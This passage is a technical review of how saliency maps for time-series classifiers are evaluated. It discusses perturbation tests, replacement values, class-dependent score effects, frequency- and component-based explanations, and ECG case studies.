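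Unnatural replacements can also hide real differences between methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found this with a classifier of breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They covered each scan patch by patch, starting with the patches a map ranked highest, and averaged the model's confidence over the process, so a lower score means a better ranking. When they covered patches with a value darker than anything in the scans, GradCAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355. With attention masking, which makes a transformer skip a patch instead of replacing it, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The dark patches had apparently disrupted the classifier so much that the order hardly mattered. However, attention masking only works for transformers, and these results come from a single classifier that got 57% of its test scans right.

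The choice of replacement values can change which attribution method ranks first on time series. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) tried 16 replacement strategies on three public datasets and counted how many predictions each of seven attribution methods could flip. On the engine-sensor dataset FordA, the most effective strategy replaced whole stretches with a value below the range of the data. A gradient method flipped the most predictions under that strategy, 2,088 of 3,601, but occlusion flipped the most when the replacement was zeros. Schlegel and Keim liken the out-of-range values to an adversarial attack, an input designed to fool a model, and doubt that they reveal how the model handles normal data.

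Schlegel and Keim recommend Kernel SHAP overall. On recordings of electrical devices, replacing the readings it ranked highest with the dataset's maximum flipped 8,906 of 8,926 predictions. But *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) compared six methods on 20 public datasets with three kinds of network, and Kernel SHAP came last in every combination. The studies used different models and replacements, but counting flips may also have contributed to the disagreement. A flip counts the same whether it takes 1% of the readings or 75%, and almost any ranking will flip a prediction if the test replaces enough of the series. Schlegel and Keim didn't include a random ranking among the seven methods they compared, which would have shown how many predictions flip regardless of which readings are replaced.

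Retraining is one way to make altered inputs familiar to a model. ROAR removes the readings that the saliency map marks and trains a new model on the remaining data. Wei and colleagues point out that the result then describes the new model, not the one that made the original predictions. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2023) introduces InterpretTime, which instead adds altered series to the original training data. The model has then seen such alterations before the test and needs no retraining.

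InterpretTime suits people who control the training. An auditor who receives a finished model would have to train another one, which has the same problem as ROAR. Training on altered series may also change which evidence a model relies on, so the method doesn't help much with a model trained without it.

An easier precaution is to repeat the test with several replacements. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) does this for a classifier that describes each stretch of a series by how closely it matches various learned patterns, using shares that add up to one. Setting all the shares to zero gives the classifier an input it could never normally receive, so the researchers also ran the test with equal shares and with the average shares from the training data.

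### Scattered points and whole stretches

Even when a test replaces the same number of readings for two maps, performance can fall by different amounts. *Signal or noise?* (2026) applied 12 attribution methods to 90 networks that classify electrocardiograms and measured their performance by AUROC, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0.5 for guessing. Altering the 30% of the input that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the AUROC to about 0.50. With GradCAM's ranking, it was still 0.92.

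This result may be weaker evidence for SmoothGrad than it looks, because the shape of the maps may explain part of the gap. GradCAM was one of the best methods on the single-point test of Löffler and colleagues. Suppose a recording contains ten heartbeats. A scattered map can damage all ten, while a smooth map with the same number of highlighted readings may cover three beats completely and leave seven intact, which may be enough for the model to classify the recording.

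An auditor can check for this by shifting each map in time, so that its highlights keep their shape but land in the wrong place. If altering the points highlighted by the shifted maps harms the model's predictions nearly as much as altering those highlighted by the originals, a high score is weak evidence that the originals were right.

When a test replaces whole stretches of a series, its results depend on the length of the stretch. Schlegel and Keim fixed it at 10% of the series. A stretch longer than the relevant event also removes the event's surroundings, while a shorter one may leave enough of the event for the model to detect. Someone who knows roughly how long the events last can set the length accordingly. Otherwise, it makes sense to try several lengths.

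### When only one class responds

Suppose a model distinguishes class A recordings, which contain a bump, from class B recordings, which stay flat at zero. An auditor replaces the readings that the maps mark as important with zeros. In class A, this removes the bump, and the model's confidence falls by 0.85, from 0.95 to 0.10. In class B, it replaces zeros with zeros, so the model's confidence doesn't change. The average drop across the two classes is 0.425, which isn't an accurate description of either class.

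The average also depends on the proportion of recordings in each class. The same maps of the same model score 0.765 if 90% of the recordings belong to class A, but 0.085 if only 10% do. No map could have done better on class B, because the model assigns a recording to that class when it has no bump. To test the class B maps, the auditor would have to add a bump to those recordings.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found the same pattern on real data. They tested five attribution methods on four public datasets, with two kinds of convolutional network and six named replacement strategies. Their measure, the degradation score, requires two runs of each perturbation test. One run replaces the most relevant readings first, and the other replaces the least relevant first. The score is the average difference in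 the model's confidence over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{least first}} - p_i^{\text{most first}}\big)$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. General damage to the series affects both runs, so the subtraction removes much of its effect, and a random map should score about zero. Šimić, Veas and Sabol had earlier brought this kind of comparison to time series. Their *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (2025) proposes a further measure because they found flaws in the most common one.

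The degradation score is still an average over classes, so Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty for differences between them. For two classes with average scores $\mathrm{DS}_0$ and $\mathrm{DS}_1$, the adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\mathrm{DS}_1 - \mathrm{DS}_0\big|$$

If the classes are the same size, this is the score of the worse class. For the drops in the example, it is 0.425 − 0.425 = 0.

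The penalty removed most of the apparent success. One network's score on FordA, using occlusion maps and zeros as the replacement, fell from 0.205 to −0.001. Since the sample had 300 series from each class, the maps must have scored about 0.41 for one class and about zero for the other. On Wafer, a semiconductor manufacturing dataset, the other network's best average fell from 0.329 to 0.038. Scores fell less on a dataset with seven classes, but the penalty may understate the problem there because it averages over all pairs of classes.

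The replacement strategies with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes, so picking the one with the highest score tends to increase those differences. Baer and colleagues suspect that the models associate particular values with particular classes, as in the example. Consistent with this, the results changed when they replaced readings with different constants between −2 and 2. On FordB, 0.5 usually worked better than zero. These results don't prove the explanation, and they come from only four datasets, but an auditor can easily check for the problem by reporting scores for each class.

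### Perturbation scores against known locations

A difference between classes could also be genuine, if an attribution method makes better maps for one class than for the other. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, by the same four researchers, examines this with artificial data. They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random position in each series of 150 noisy readings. Both classes in a dataset had the same kind of pattern, but it was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. Four patterns and these two contrasts gave eight datasets. The researchers then scored the maps from three methods both by how well they located the pattern and by the degradation score.

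The maps located the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. For example, one network's occlusion maps of sine waves had a location score of 0.681 for the strong wave and 0.308 for the weak one. With zeros as the replacement, their degradation scores were 0.231 for the strong wave and 0.561 for the weak one. Across all datasets and classes, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

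The quality of the maps seemed to differ between classes, but the perturbation test usually gave the better score to the class whose maps were worse at locating the pattern. The location score can also be wrong, because a model may need only part of the pattern, such as the edges of a sudden change in level. The experiment doesn't show which score was right in each case. Label auditing needs maps that show where an event begins and ends. But if the two scores disagree this much on such simple data, a good perturbation score is weak evidence that a map does this.

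### Tests that resemble the method

A method may do well partly because the test works in much the same way, as RISE may have in the experiment with bird outlines. This could be why occlusion often scored slightly higher than the other methods in Baer and colleagues' experiments. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and presents a method for images that directly optimizes the scores of two perturbation tests, the usual deletion test and the insertion test, which starts from an empty input and restores the highest-ranked parts first.

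Some methods pass certain tests by construction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of testing whether a map's scores add up to the change in the model's output, which they always do for methods such as Integrated Gradients. There's nothing wrong with designing a method this way, but passing the test is then not independent evidence in its favor.

The same difficulty affects *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tries to avoid unnatural inputs by replacing parts of a series with new ones from a generative model, a program that produces plausible examples of the data. GRAIL divides a series into regions, such as the successive waves of a heartbeat, and describes each by a few features, such as its level, slope and peak. To remove a region, it draws new values for these features from other series and generates a stretch that has those values and joins up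 with the neighbouring regions. It then assigns credit to each region using a variant of the Shapley value.

The GRAIL paper compares its method with twelve others on six datasets, using 20 to 100 series from each. It measures the rank correlation between the importance a map gives each region and the change in the model's output when the test removes that region. It calculates this correlation once with GRAIL's generated replacements for the removed regions and once with ordinary replacements. The table shows the results for the version of GRAIL that receives its regions in advance.

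| Dataset | GRAIL, generated | Best other method, generated | GRAIL, ordinary | Best other method, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Artificial series with extra variables | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| Heartbeats (MIT-BIH and QT) | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| Heartbeats (LUDB) | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| FordA | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
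| Wafer | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL beats every other method on every dataset when the test uses generated replacements, but it never comes first when the test uses ordinary ones. Menadjiev and colleagues write that GRAIL still wins on real data with ordinary replacements, though their own results contradict this.

Scoring all the methods with the same generated replacements favors GRAIL, because GRAIL computes its maps from the model's responses to replacements from that same generator. Ordinary replacements favor most of the other methods, which compute their maps with something similar. Menadjiev and colleagues call this problem teaching to the test and, to their credit, report both sets of scores. A fairer comparison would use a generator that none of the methods had used.

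The choice of generator affects the scores a good deal. In a separate run on the artificial series, replacing GRAIL's standard generator with a neural network lowered its score on generated replacements slightly, from 0.662 to 0.610, but raised its score on ordinary replacements from −0.092 to 0.335.

Generated replacements may also be unnatural. Menadjiev and colleagues checked whether real readings fell within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should. The generator scored between 0.23 and 0.40 on their measure of the mismatch, where 0 is perfect, which they consider large. It fitted the artificial series much worse than the heartbeats, and GRAIL's lead with generated replacements was also largest on the artificial series.

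GRAIL can also run into the class problem. By default, it draws the features of a removed region from normal series, so it replaces part of a normal heartbeat with another normal region, much as zeros replaced zeros in class B. Drawing the features from other groups hardly changed the average scores, but an average could hide a difference between classes. A plausible heartbeat is still a better replacement than a flat line in principle, so generated replacements are worth including in a set of tests, though not as a substitute for the others.

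### An average score and a single map

Using a saliency map to check whether a particular label is wrong requires that map to be faithful. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) shows that an average result guarantees little about any one map. Kechyn tested a network that forecasts daily sales of grocery items, using 30 series picked at random from 174,685. Masking inputs in the map's order of importance affected the forecast more than masking them in random order, by 0.217 on average (p < 0.001). In the insertion test, the map's order had an average advantage of 0.271 (p < 0.01).

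But the standard deviation of the advantage between series was 0.24 in the deletion test and 0.44 in the insertion test. If the advantages followed a normal distribution, the map would do no better than a random order for nearly one in five series in the deletion test and more than one in four in the insertion test. The small p-values only show that the average advantage is unlikely to be zero. Testing more series would make them smaller without improving the maps. Kechyn also warns against assuming that the maps explain every series equally well.

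The maps that passed this test also may not have come from the method the paper proposes. That method reveals groups of inputs one after another and records how the forecast changes, but the test seems to have ranked the inputs with a gradient-based version of SHAP.

The 2024 study, by Wei and two InterpretTime researchers, takes up the same problem. One example uses DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Altering the 15% of readings that DeepSHAP ranked highest lowered the model's score by an average of 0.66, on a scale where 1 is a complete loss. Of the four series shown, two had a large drop and two had almost none. The top-ranked readings clustered on the short burst that distinguished the classes in the two series with a large drop, but were spread over the whole series in the other two.

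A good map can still produce a small drop, because the model's predicted probability may be so high that removing relevant evidence hardly changes it. Wei and colleagues checked this by training a model to give better-calibrated probabilities. The drops became more consistent, but the ranking of the attribution methods stayed the same.

They suggest describing the distribution of drops by its skewness (how lopsided it is) and its kurtosis (how sharp its peak and how heavy its tails are). Ideally, nearly all the drops are close to 1 and only a few are lower, which gives strongly negative skewness and high kurtosis. Methods with good averages were usually, but not always, more consistent.

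Skewness and kurtosis can each mislead on their own. A symmetric distribution has zero skewness whether the drops cluster in the middle or split evenly between very high and very low values. Kernel SHAP had high kurtosis in one experiment because it failed almost everywhere, and nearly all its drops were therefore close to zero. A histogram for each class would show both problems.

If a decision depends on one map, the auditor can also run the test on that series alone and compare the map with, say, 99 random or shifted ones. If the map lowers the model's confidence more than 95 of those do, it has probably found something the model relies on in this series, though perhaps not everything.

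### Which tests to run together

A method that passes the sanity check should go through the perturbation test several times, replacing single points in some runs and stretches in others, and using at least two different replacements. In a standardized series, zero and the average are the same value, so they count as one replacement. A better second choice is a stretch from a series of another class, which can test classes that the model recognises by the absence of a pattern. Each run needs a random or shifted map for comparison, and separate results for each class. Data with a planted pattern, similar in length and number of channels to the real data, can then show whether the method identifies the right locations.

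Schlegel and Keim advise combining the results of several strategies. That may be sensible for choosing a method, but an auditor should first look at the results separately, because their disagreements are informative. If a map beats a random one with only one of the replacement values, the model is probably reacting to that value, and the result is weak evidence. If the map succeeds when single points are replaced but not when stretches are, this suggests that the evidence is spread over several places, or that the map scores well because it is scattered. If the map does well for only one class, the auditor has no evidence for the other class until there is a replacement that can change the model's output for that class.

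A saliency map can score well on perturbation tests but miss much of a planted pattern. Such a map can help explain a prediction, but it is a poor guide to where a label should start or stop.

In *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) replace the values that a saliency map marks, using four kinds of replacement, and measure the effect on a committee of independent classifiers. This shows whether the marked values help to tell the classes apart in general, not whether the audited model used them. If the replacement hurts the audited model's performance but not the committee's, the map may still be faithful, and the model may be relying on something the other classifiers don't need.

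## Choosing whether to explain in time, in frequency or in another form

A saliency map over time steps can do well on perturbation tests and still be unreadable, because some cues span the whole recording. For example, power lines often add a faint hum of 50 or 60 cycles per second from start to finish. Other such cues are a slow drift in a sensor's level and the dominant frequency of an engine. If a model relies on one of these, the map spreads the importance across the series, and the auditor has to guess what the cue was. Attribution methods can score frequencies, trends or other components instead, so the auditor has to choose a form that suits the cue.

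### A wave in a time map

Suppose a series of 100 time steps consists of a single cosine wave that goes through 5 cycles. A linear model has weights of the same shape, so it gives a high score to series that contain this wave:

$$x_n = \cos\frac{2\pi \cdot 5n}{100} \qquad w_n = \frac{1}{50}\cos\frac{2\pi \cdot 5n}{100} \qquad S = \sum_{n=0}^{99} w_n x_n = 1$$

Gradient times input gives each step the score $w_n x_n$. The ten steps at the wave's peaks and troughs get 0.02 each, or 2% of the total. The ten steps where the wave crosses zero get zero, and the other 80 fall in between, so the map shows evenly spaced stripes. The scores are correct, but they don't show whether the model responds to large values, to turning points or to the wave's frequency.

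The Fourier transform expresses this series as a sum of waves, each with a whole number of cycles from 0 (a constant level) to 50. The series contains only the wave with 5 cycles, so an attribution to frequencies gives the whole score of 1 to frequency 5 and 0 to the others.

Fourier-transforming the time map gives a misleading result. Since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2\theta)$, the map is the sum of a constant and a wave with 10 cycles. Its transform has peaks at 0 and 10 and nothing at 5, so an engineer might look for a vibration at twice the real frequency. If the series also contains a wave that the model ignores, say one with 12 cycles, the transformed map has peaks at 0, 7, 10 and 17, none of which are in the series. The attribution to frequencies still puts everything at 5.

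Trends cause a different problem. Suppose the readings climb steadily from 0 to 10, and the model's output is the last reading minus the first. Gradient times input gives the last step a score of 10 and every other step zero. Those scores are correct for this model, but they make it look as if something happened at the end of the recording.

### Experiments with trained networks

The same difficulty arises with trained networks. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, compared maps for classes that differ in a short pattern with maps for classes that differ in what they call a latent feature, such as a dominant frequency. In four of the ten simulated experiments, the classes differed in a pattern that filled one fifth of the series and appeared at the start, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, the classes differed in the frequency,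 amplitude or phase (shift in time) of a wave. Each feature had one experiment with a single sine wave and one with ten.

In one study, researchers trained six classifiers, including LSTMs, convolutional networks and a TCN. They applied Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. All four attribution methods systematically failed to give interpretable maps when the classes differed in a latent feature.

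The accuracies in *What about the Latent Space?* help to separate failures of the models from failures of the maps. Every classifier was more than 90% accurate when the classes differed in frequency or amplitude, so the models had evidently learned the difference even though the maps didn't show it. When the classes differed in phase, however, two of the LSTMs reached only 52% and 54%, hardly better than guessing between two classes, so their maps could reveal little about the difference, whichever saliency method was used.

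"Failure" can also mean that a map is correct but unreadable, as in the cosine example. This may be why Schröder and colleagues think it is worth redesigning Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to score latent features, because if the time scores are sound, only their form needs to change.

They advise auditors to compare maps from several kinds of saliency method. If the maps highlight one segment, the model probably uses a local pattern. If the maps make no sense, the auditor can look at a similar series from another class. In the amplitude and phase experiments, such pairs showed the difference correctly. But a map can make no sense because the method is bad, so an unreadable time map is a reason to try another form but isn't evidence of a latent feature.

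### An inverse transform in front of the model

A model trained on readings can't take frequencies as its input. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) solves this by placing an inverse Fourier transform in front of the model. This extra layer turns frequencies back into the original readings, so the model gives the same output without retraining. The attribution method can then treat the frequencies as inputs.

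With LRP, the calculation starts from the finished time map. If $R_n$ is the score of time step $n$, and $x_n^{(k)}$ is what the wave with $k$ cycles adds to the reading $x_n$, then frequency $k$ receives

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{x_n^{(k)}}{x_n}\, R_n$$

The method splits each step's score among the waves in proportion to what they add to the reading, so the total stays the same. In the cosine example, $R_n/x_n$ equals the weight $w_n$, because dividing by the reading undoes the multiplication that produced the false peaks at 0 and 10.

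Vielhaben and colleagues tested this with a small network that detected any combination of four frequencies in artificial series of 2,560 steps, with more than 99% accuracy. LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input each assigned 94% of their positive scores to the four frequencies, compared with 51% for the plain gradient. With much more noise in the series, the shares fell to 80% for the three methods and 46% for the plain gradient.

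They then added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the recordings of "zero" only, and trained a network to recognise spoken digits. The network learned this cue and classified 98% of recordings with added noise as "zero", whatever the digit. In the frequency map for one spoken zero, most of the score was below 50 Hz, where the noise was. In the time map, the score was spread over the whole recording, including the silence before and after the word.

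The researchers conclude that only the frequency forms can reveal such a shortcut. That is a little too strong. A model that recognises speech has no good reason to rely on silence, so the time map could have raised the suspicion of a shortcut, although it couldn't have identified the cue as low-frequency noise.

A second case is less convincing. In a classifier of single heartbeats with 95.3% accuracy, frequency 0, which is the average level of the recording, received the highest score in 44.3% of the test recordings. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the model relies on this average instead of the features a cardiologist would use. But with a baseline of zero, the average's score reflects its full distance from zero even if it is nearly the same in every recording, like the sensor that always read 10 in the earlier example. They also padded each beat to a fixed length, so the average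 may partly reflect how long the beat lasted, which can be medically relevant. Adding a small constant to the recordings and checking whether the output changes would be a useful first check.

A frequency map of a whole recording doesn't show when a tone occurred. The short-time Fourier transform divides the series into windows and analyses each one, which gives a score for every combination of time and frequency. Shorter windows locate a tone more precisely in time but blur its frequency. A half-second window can't separate tones less than about 2 Hz apart. In the artificial test, the share of the score on the right frequencies fell from 94% to 80% with windows half the length of the series, and to 36% with windows a tenth of its length.

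### Other reversible forms

The same trick works with any transformation that can be reversed. Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Explanation Space*, write the wrapped model as

$$M'(z) = M\big(F^{-1}(z)\big), \qquad z = F(x)$$

where $M$ is the original model and $F$ the transformation. An auditor can apply an existing attribution method to $M'$ without modifying it, although gradient methods need a transformation with usable derivatives.

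Besides frequencies, they suggest two forms that give zero a clearer meaning. The difference form scores the change from each reading to the next, so a flat stretch becomes a row of zeros. It also makes the trend example readable, because each of the 99 small increases gets the same score. On artificial series with large, slow swings and a small local pattern, occlusion missed the pattern in the readings but found it in the differences.

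The other form, called min-zero, is for data such as electricity use, where zero originally meant that nothing was switched on. Standardizing the series turns these zeros into a negative value, and methods with a zero baseline may then give high scores to stretches where nothing happens. Min-zero shifts the series so its lowest value is zero again, and stores the size of the shift as an extra value so the original series can be recovered.

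Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend Integrated Gradients to such transformations, including those that produce complex numbers, such as the Fourier transform. They checked the method on a small network whose workings they knew, made up of one filter, a ReLU and an average. If the input is a wave of amplitude $a$ and the filter multiplies waves of that frequency by $b$, the network outputs $ab/\pi$. The method gives exactly this score to the wave's frequency and zero to all other frequencies.

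They also explained a network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist. For one recording, where the error was less than one beat per minute, the saliency map highlighted the true heart rate and twice that rate, as expected of a pulse. For another, where the error was about 27 beats per minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart, probably caused by movement.

Across recordings, deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of time steps changed it by 10.13. This difference doesn't show that the frequency map is more accurate. In the cosine example both maps are exactly right, but the wave has only one frequency and spans many time steps, so deleting that one frequency out of 51 lowers the score by 100%, while deleting the top three time steps lowers it by 6%.

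A fairer test is to compare a map with a random choice in the same form, as Kechris and colleagues did for an epileptic seizure detector. Each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise. Independent component analysis separates this mixture into sources that vary independently. When the researchers kept only the source with the highest score, the predicted probability of a seizure changed by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 when they kept only a random source.

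### Bands instead of single frequencies

Real tones seldom fit a whole number of cycles into a recording. If the wave in the example had 5.5 cycles and the model's weights matched it, frequency 5 would get 37% of the score and frequency 6 would get 44%, with the remaining 19% spread thinly over the other frequencies. An auditor could mistake this single tone for two.

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, score bands of neighbouring frequencies instead. A set of $L$ filters splits the series into bands, and a mask gives each band a weight $m_l$ between 0 and 1. Adding up the weighted bands produces a masked series, which goes through the model. Gradient descent then looks for the mask that minimises

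$$D(\hat y, \hat y^M) + \lambda \max\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l - r,\; 0\Big)$$

$D$ measures how much the output for the masked series, $\hat y^M$, differs from the original output, $\hat y$. The second term penalises masks whose average weight exceeds $r$, which is typically 0.05 to 0.15. The result is a small set of bands that is enough to preserve the prediction.

To compare methods, Brüsch and colleagues kept only the 10% of frequencies that each method ranked highest and recorded the model's average probability for the true class. FreqRISE, one of the other methods, works like RISE but hides frequencies.

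| Task | Random choice | Integrated Gradients | FreqRISE | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| Physical activity | 0.245 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.854 |
| Epileptic seizure | 0.819 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.928 |
| Heartbeat | 0.811 | 0.715 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Sleep stage | 0.289 | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.746 |

FLEXtime has the best average rank, but it searches for a few bands that preserve the output, which is nearly what this test measures. The researchers also used the same measure, on separate data, to choose its settings. On artificial series with known informative frequencies, FreqRISE did about as well as FLEXtime, with areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.94 and 0.90. Integrated Gradients reached 0.62. Almost all the frequencies it marked were informative, but it missed most of each informative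 range.

The heartbeat results may mean that frequency is the wrong form of explanation for that task. Integrated Gradients did worse than a random choice, and FLEXtime did only slightly better. A heartbeat has a sharp spike, which contains many frequencies, so no small set of them stands out.

Frequency bands also make a map easy to check. For a recording of the word "six", FLEXtime highlighted high frequencies that the other methods largely missed. When Brüsch and colleagues passed only those frequencies to the model, it still classified the recording as "six". An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a hum can likewise pass it only the hum's frequency band, or filter that band out. Filtering it out is also a starting point for correcting the model.

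### Components learned from the data

All these forms require someone to choose the components in advance. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, learn them from the data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each series using a few entries from a large dictionary of patterns and then rebuilds the series from that description. Its basic training objective is

$$\|x - g(c)\|^2 + \eta\,\|c\|_0$$

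Here $c$ lists how strongly each pattern, or "concept", is present, $g(c)$ is the rebuilt series and $\|c\|_0$ is the number of active concepts. A larger $\eta$ means fewer active concepts and a rougher reconstruction. TimeSAE tests whether the model uses a concept by changing that concept's strength, rebuilding the series and measuring the change in the model's output. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals.

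Researchers often apply sparse autoencoders to a network's internal activations, but TimeSAE applies one to the series itself, so its dictionary can contain patterns that the model ignores. Changing the concepts is therefore essential to find out which ones affect the model's output. Another training objective helps separate the effects of different changes.

Oublal and colleagues report that TimeSAE gives more faithful explanations than leading alternatives across eight datasets. They also prove that it ranks the effects of two changes correctly if its errors are small enough compared with the difference between the effects. The proof assumes that the model gives nearly the same output for the rebuilt series as for the original.

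Auditors can and should check this last condition directly, because a weak cue is easy to lose. A hum with a tenth of the main signal's amplitude may carry only 1% of its energy, so leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction error, even if the model depends on it. Learned concepts also come without names, so someone still has to work out whether a concept is a hum or, for example, a legitimate vibration of the machine.

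### Matching the form to the cue

Auditors should choose the form of explanation based on what they know about the signal and what they want to find out, preferably before seeing any maps. Auditing labels always requires a form that includes time, because labels have a start and an end. For shortcuts, the choice depends on the suspected cue.

| Suspected cue | Suitable form | What the form can't show well |
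|---|---|---|
| An event at a particular moment | Time steps | A steady tone or rhythm |
| A hum or other steady tone | Frequencies or bands | When it occurred |
| A tone that comes and goes | Time and frequency together | Exact timing and exact frequency at once |
| A drift or slow change in level | Trend and seasonal parts, or differences | Short events (trend) or the overall level (differences) |
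| One source mixed into several channels | Independent components | Which sensor recorded it |

If nothing is known about the cue, it makes sense to compute at least a time map and a frequency map and report both. Rezaei and Liu suggest automatically picking the form with the sparsest map, since sparse maps are easier to read. But the choice depends on how sparsity is measured. For a recording of an electrical device, the frequency map was slightly simpler than the time map by entropy (3.35 against 3.50, where lower is simpler), but the time map was clearly sparser by their own measure (0.80 against 0.40, where higher is sparser). A sparse map also isn't necessarily faithful, and choosing the sparsest one brings back the bias of judging maps by their looks.

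The amount of extra computation varies widely between methods. LRP needs almost no extra computation for a frequency map because it reuses the time map, while Integrated Gradients needs an inverse transform at every step along its path. FLEXtime runs 1,000 optimization steps for each series, and TimeSAE requires training a second network. With every method, each new form also needs its own tests, because a method that tests well in time may not test well in another form.

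An evenly spread map is the clearest sign that the explanation is in the wrong form. If a series contains a single spike and the model uses only that time step, the time map highlights exactly that step, but no frequency gets more than 2% of the score. This is the reverse of the cosine example. If the maps are spread out in both time and frequency, the model may be using a tone that comes and goes, a trend, or several cues at once. Another warning sign is a large change in the model's output when it receives only the highlighted components.

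Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice of form can produce clean-looking but misleading maps. For example, splitting a series into a trend and a seasonal part always gives a map with two scores, even if the model relies on a single spike unrelated to either.

Even when frequency is the right form for an explanation, a frequency map can leave out how the model's score depends on when the wave starts. If the cosine in the example shifts by five time steps, a quarter of a cycle, the score falls from 1 to 0 although the frequency is the same. The original map correctly puts all the importance at frequency 5, but it doesn't show this dependence. Shifting the recording slightly and running the model again would reveal it.

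## Drawing conclusions about the signal from a faithful map

People who use saliency maps often want to learn about the signal as well as the model. The best examples come from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Cardiologists have names for the parts of a heartbeat and written rules for which parts indicate which disease, so researchers can compare a map with a rule that predates the model.

On an ECG, each heartbeat appears as a small P-wave, then a tall, sharp QRS complex, then a broader T-wave. The R-peak is the high point of the QRS complex. A standard recording has 12 channels, called leads, such as V1 and aVF. Each lead shows the heart's electrical activity from a different direction.

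### Maps averaged over many heartbeats

A single map can be a fluke, and researchers may pick the one that looks best. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) therefore combined maps from many beats and patients. They trained two convolutional networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs, and computed gradient maps. They cut out each beat, from 300 milliseconds before the R-peak to 500 milliseconds after it, and combined the beats from the 100 recordings with the highest predictions for each diagnosis. They used another network to split the recordings into named segments, and calculated how much saliency each segment received in each lead.

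| Diagnosis | Textbook sign | Where the maps were strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged left ventricle | Tall R-peak in V5 and deep S-wave in V1 | R-peaks in V5, V1 and V6 |
| Left bundle branch block (delayed activation of the left ventricle) | QRS complex at least 120 milliseconds wide, with a typical shape in V1 | R-peak in V1 |
| Old heart attack, front wall | No R-peak in V1 to V3 | From the start of the QRS complex to the R-peak in V1 and V2 |
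| Old heart attack, lower wall | Long, deep Q-waves in II, III and aVF | Q-waves in aVL, II, aVF and III |

Wagner and colleagues see good agreement between the maps and the textbook, but it isn't complete. Several rules for diagnosing an enlarged ventricle use the depth of the S-wave, the dip after the R-peak, but the maps hardly highlighted that wave.

In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) examined an existing network trained on more than two million ECGs from Brazil. They averaged Integrated Gradients maps over 200 healthy recordings, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 with atrial fibrillation. In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers no longer contract in a coordinated way, so the P-waves disappear and the beats come at irregular intervals.

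In the healthy recordings, the P-waves had strongly negative scores for atrial fibrillation. The network apparently uses a visible P-wave as evidence against the disease, as a cardiologist would. T-waves pointing in the normal direction counted against left bundle branch block. The results were much the same on PTB-XL, which was recorded in another country with older equipment.

In the averaged maps, the highest scores for atrial fibrillation were on the QRS complexes, which have a similar shape in healthy people. Bender and colleagues assume that the network uses the irregular spacing of the beats, but these maps can't show whether it does. They also can't show whether it uses the width of the QRS complex.

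Wagner and colleagues used concept activation vectors to test whether the networks relied on QRS width. They trained a linear classifier to recognise, from a network's internal activations, whether a recording had a wide QRS complex. They then measured whether moving the activations in the direction of "wide" raised the score for left bundle branch block. It did so consistently across ten trainings of both networks. In some layers the networks also used signs of the patient's age and sex, which a highlighted R-peak would not reveal. This method is also uncertain, because the direction for "wide" may also represent something that often occurs with a wide complex.

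### Agreement with the textbook as evidence

A map that highlights what a cardiologist expects is plausible by definition, but this agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if an unfaithful map would probably have disagreed. In these studies, much of the agreement was hard to avoid because all the signs in the table lie in the QRS complex, which usually has the largest amplitudes in the recording. Any method that favours large amplitudes would therefore match the textbook on timing.

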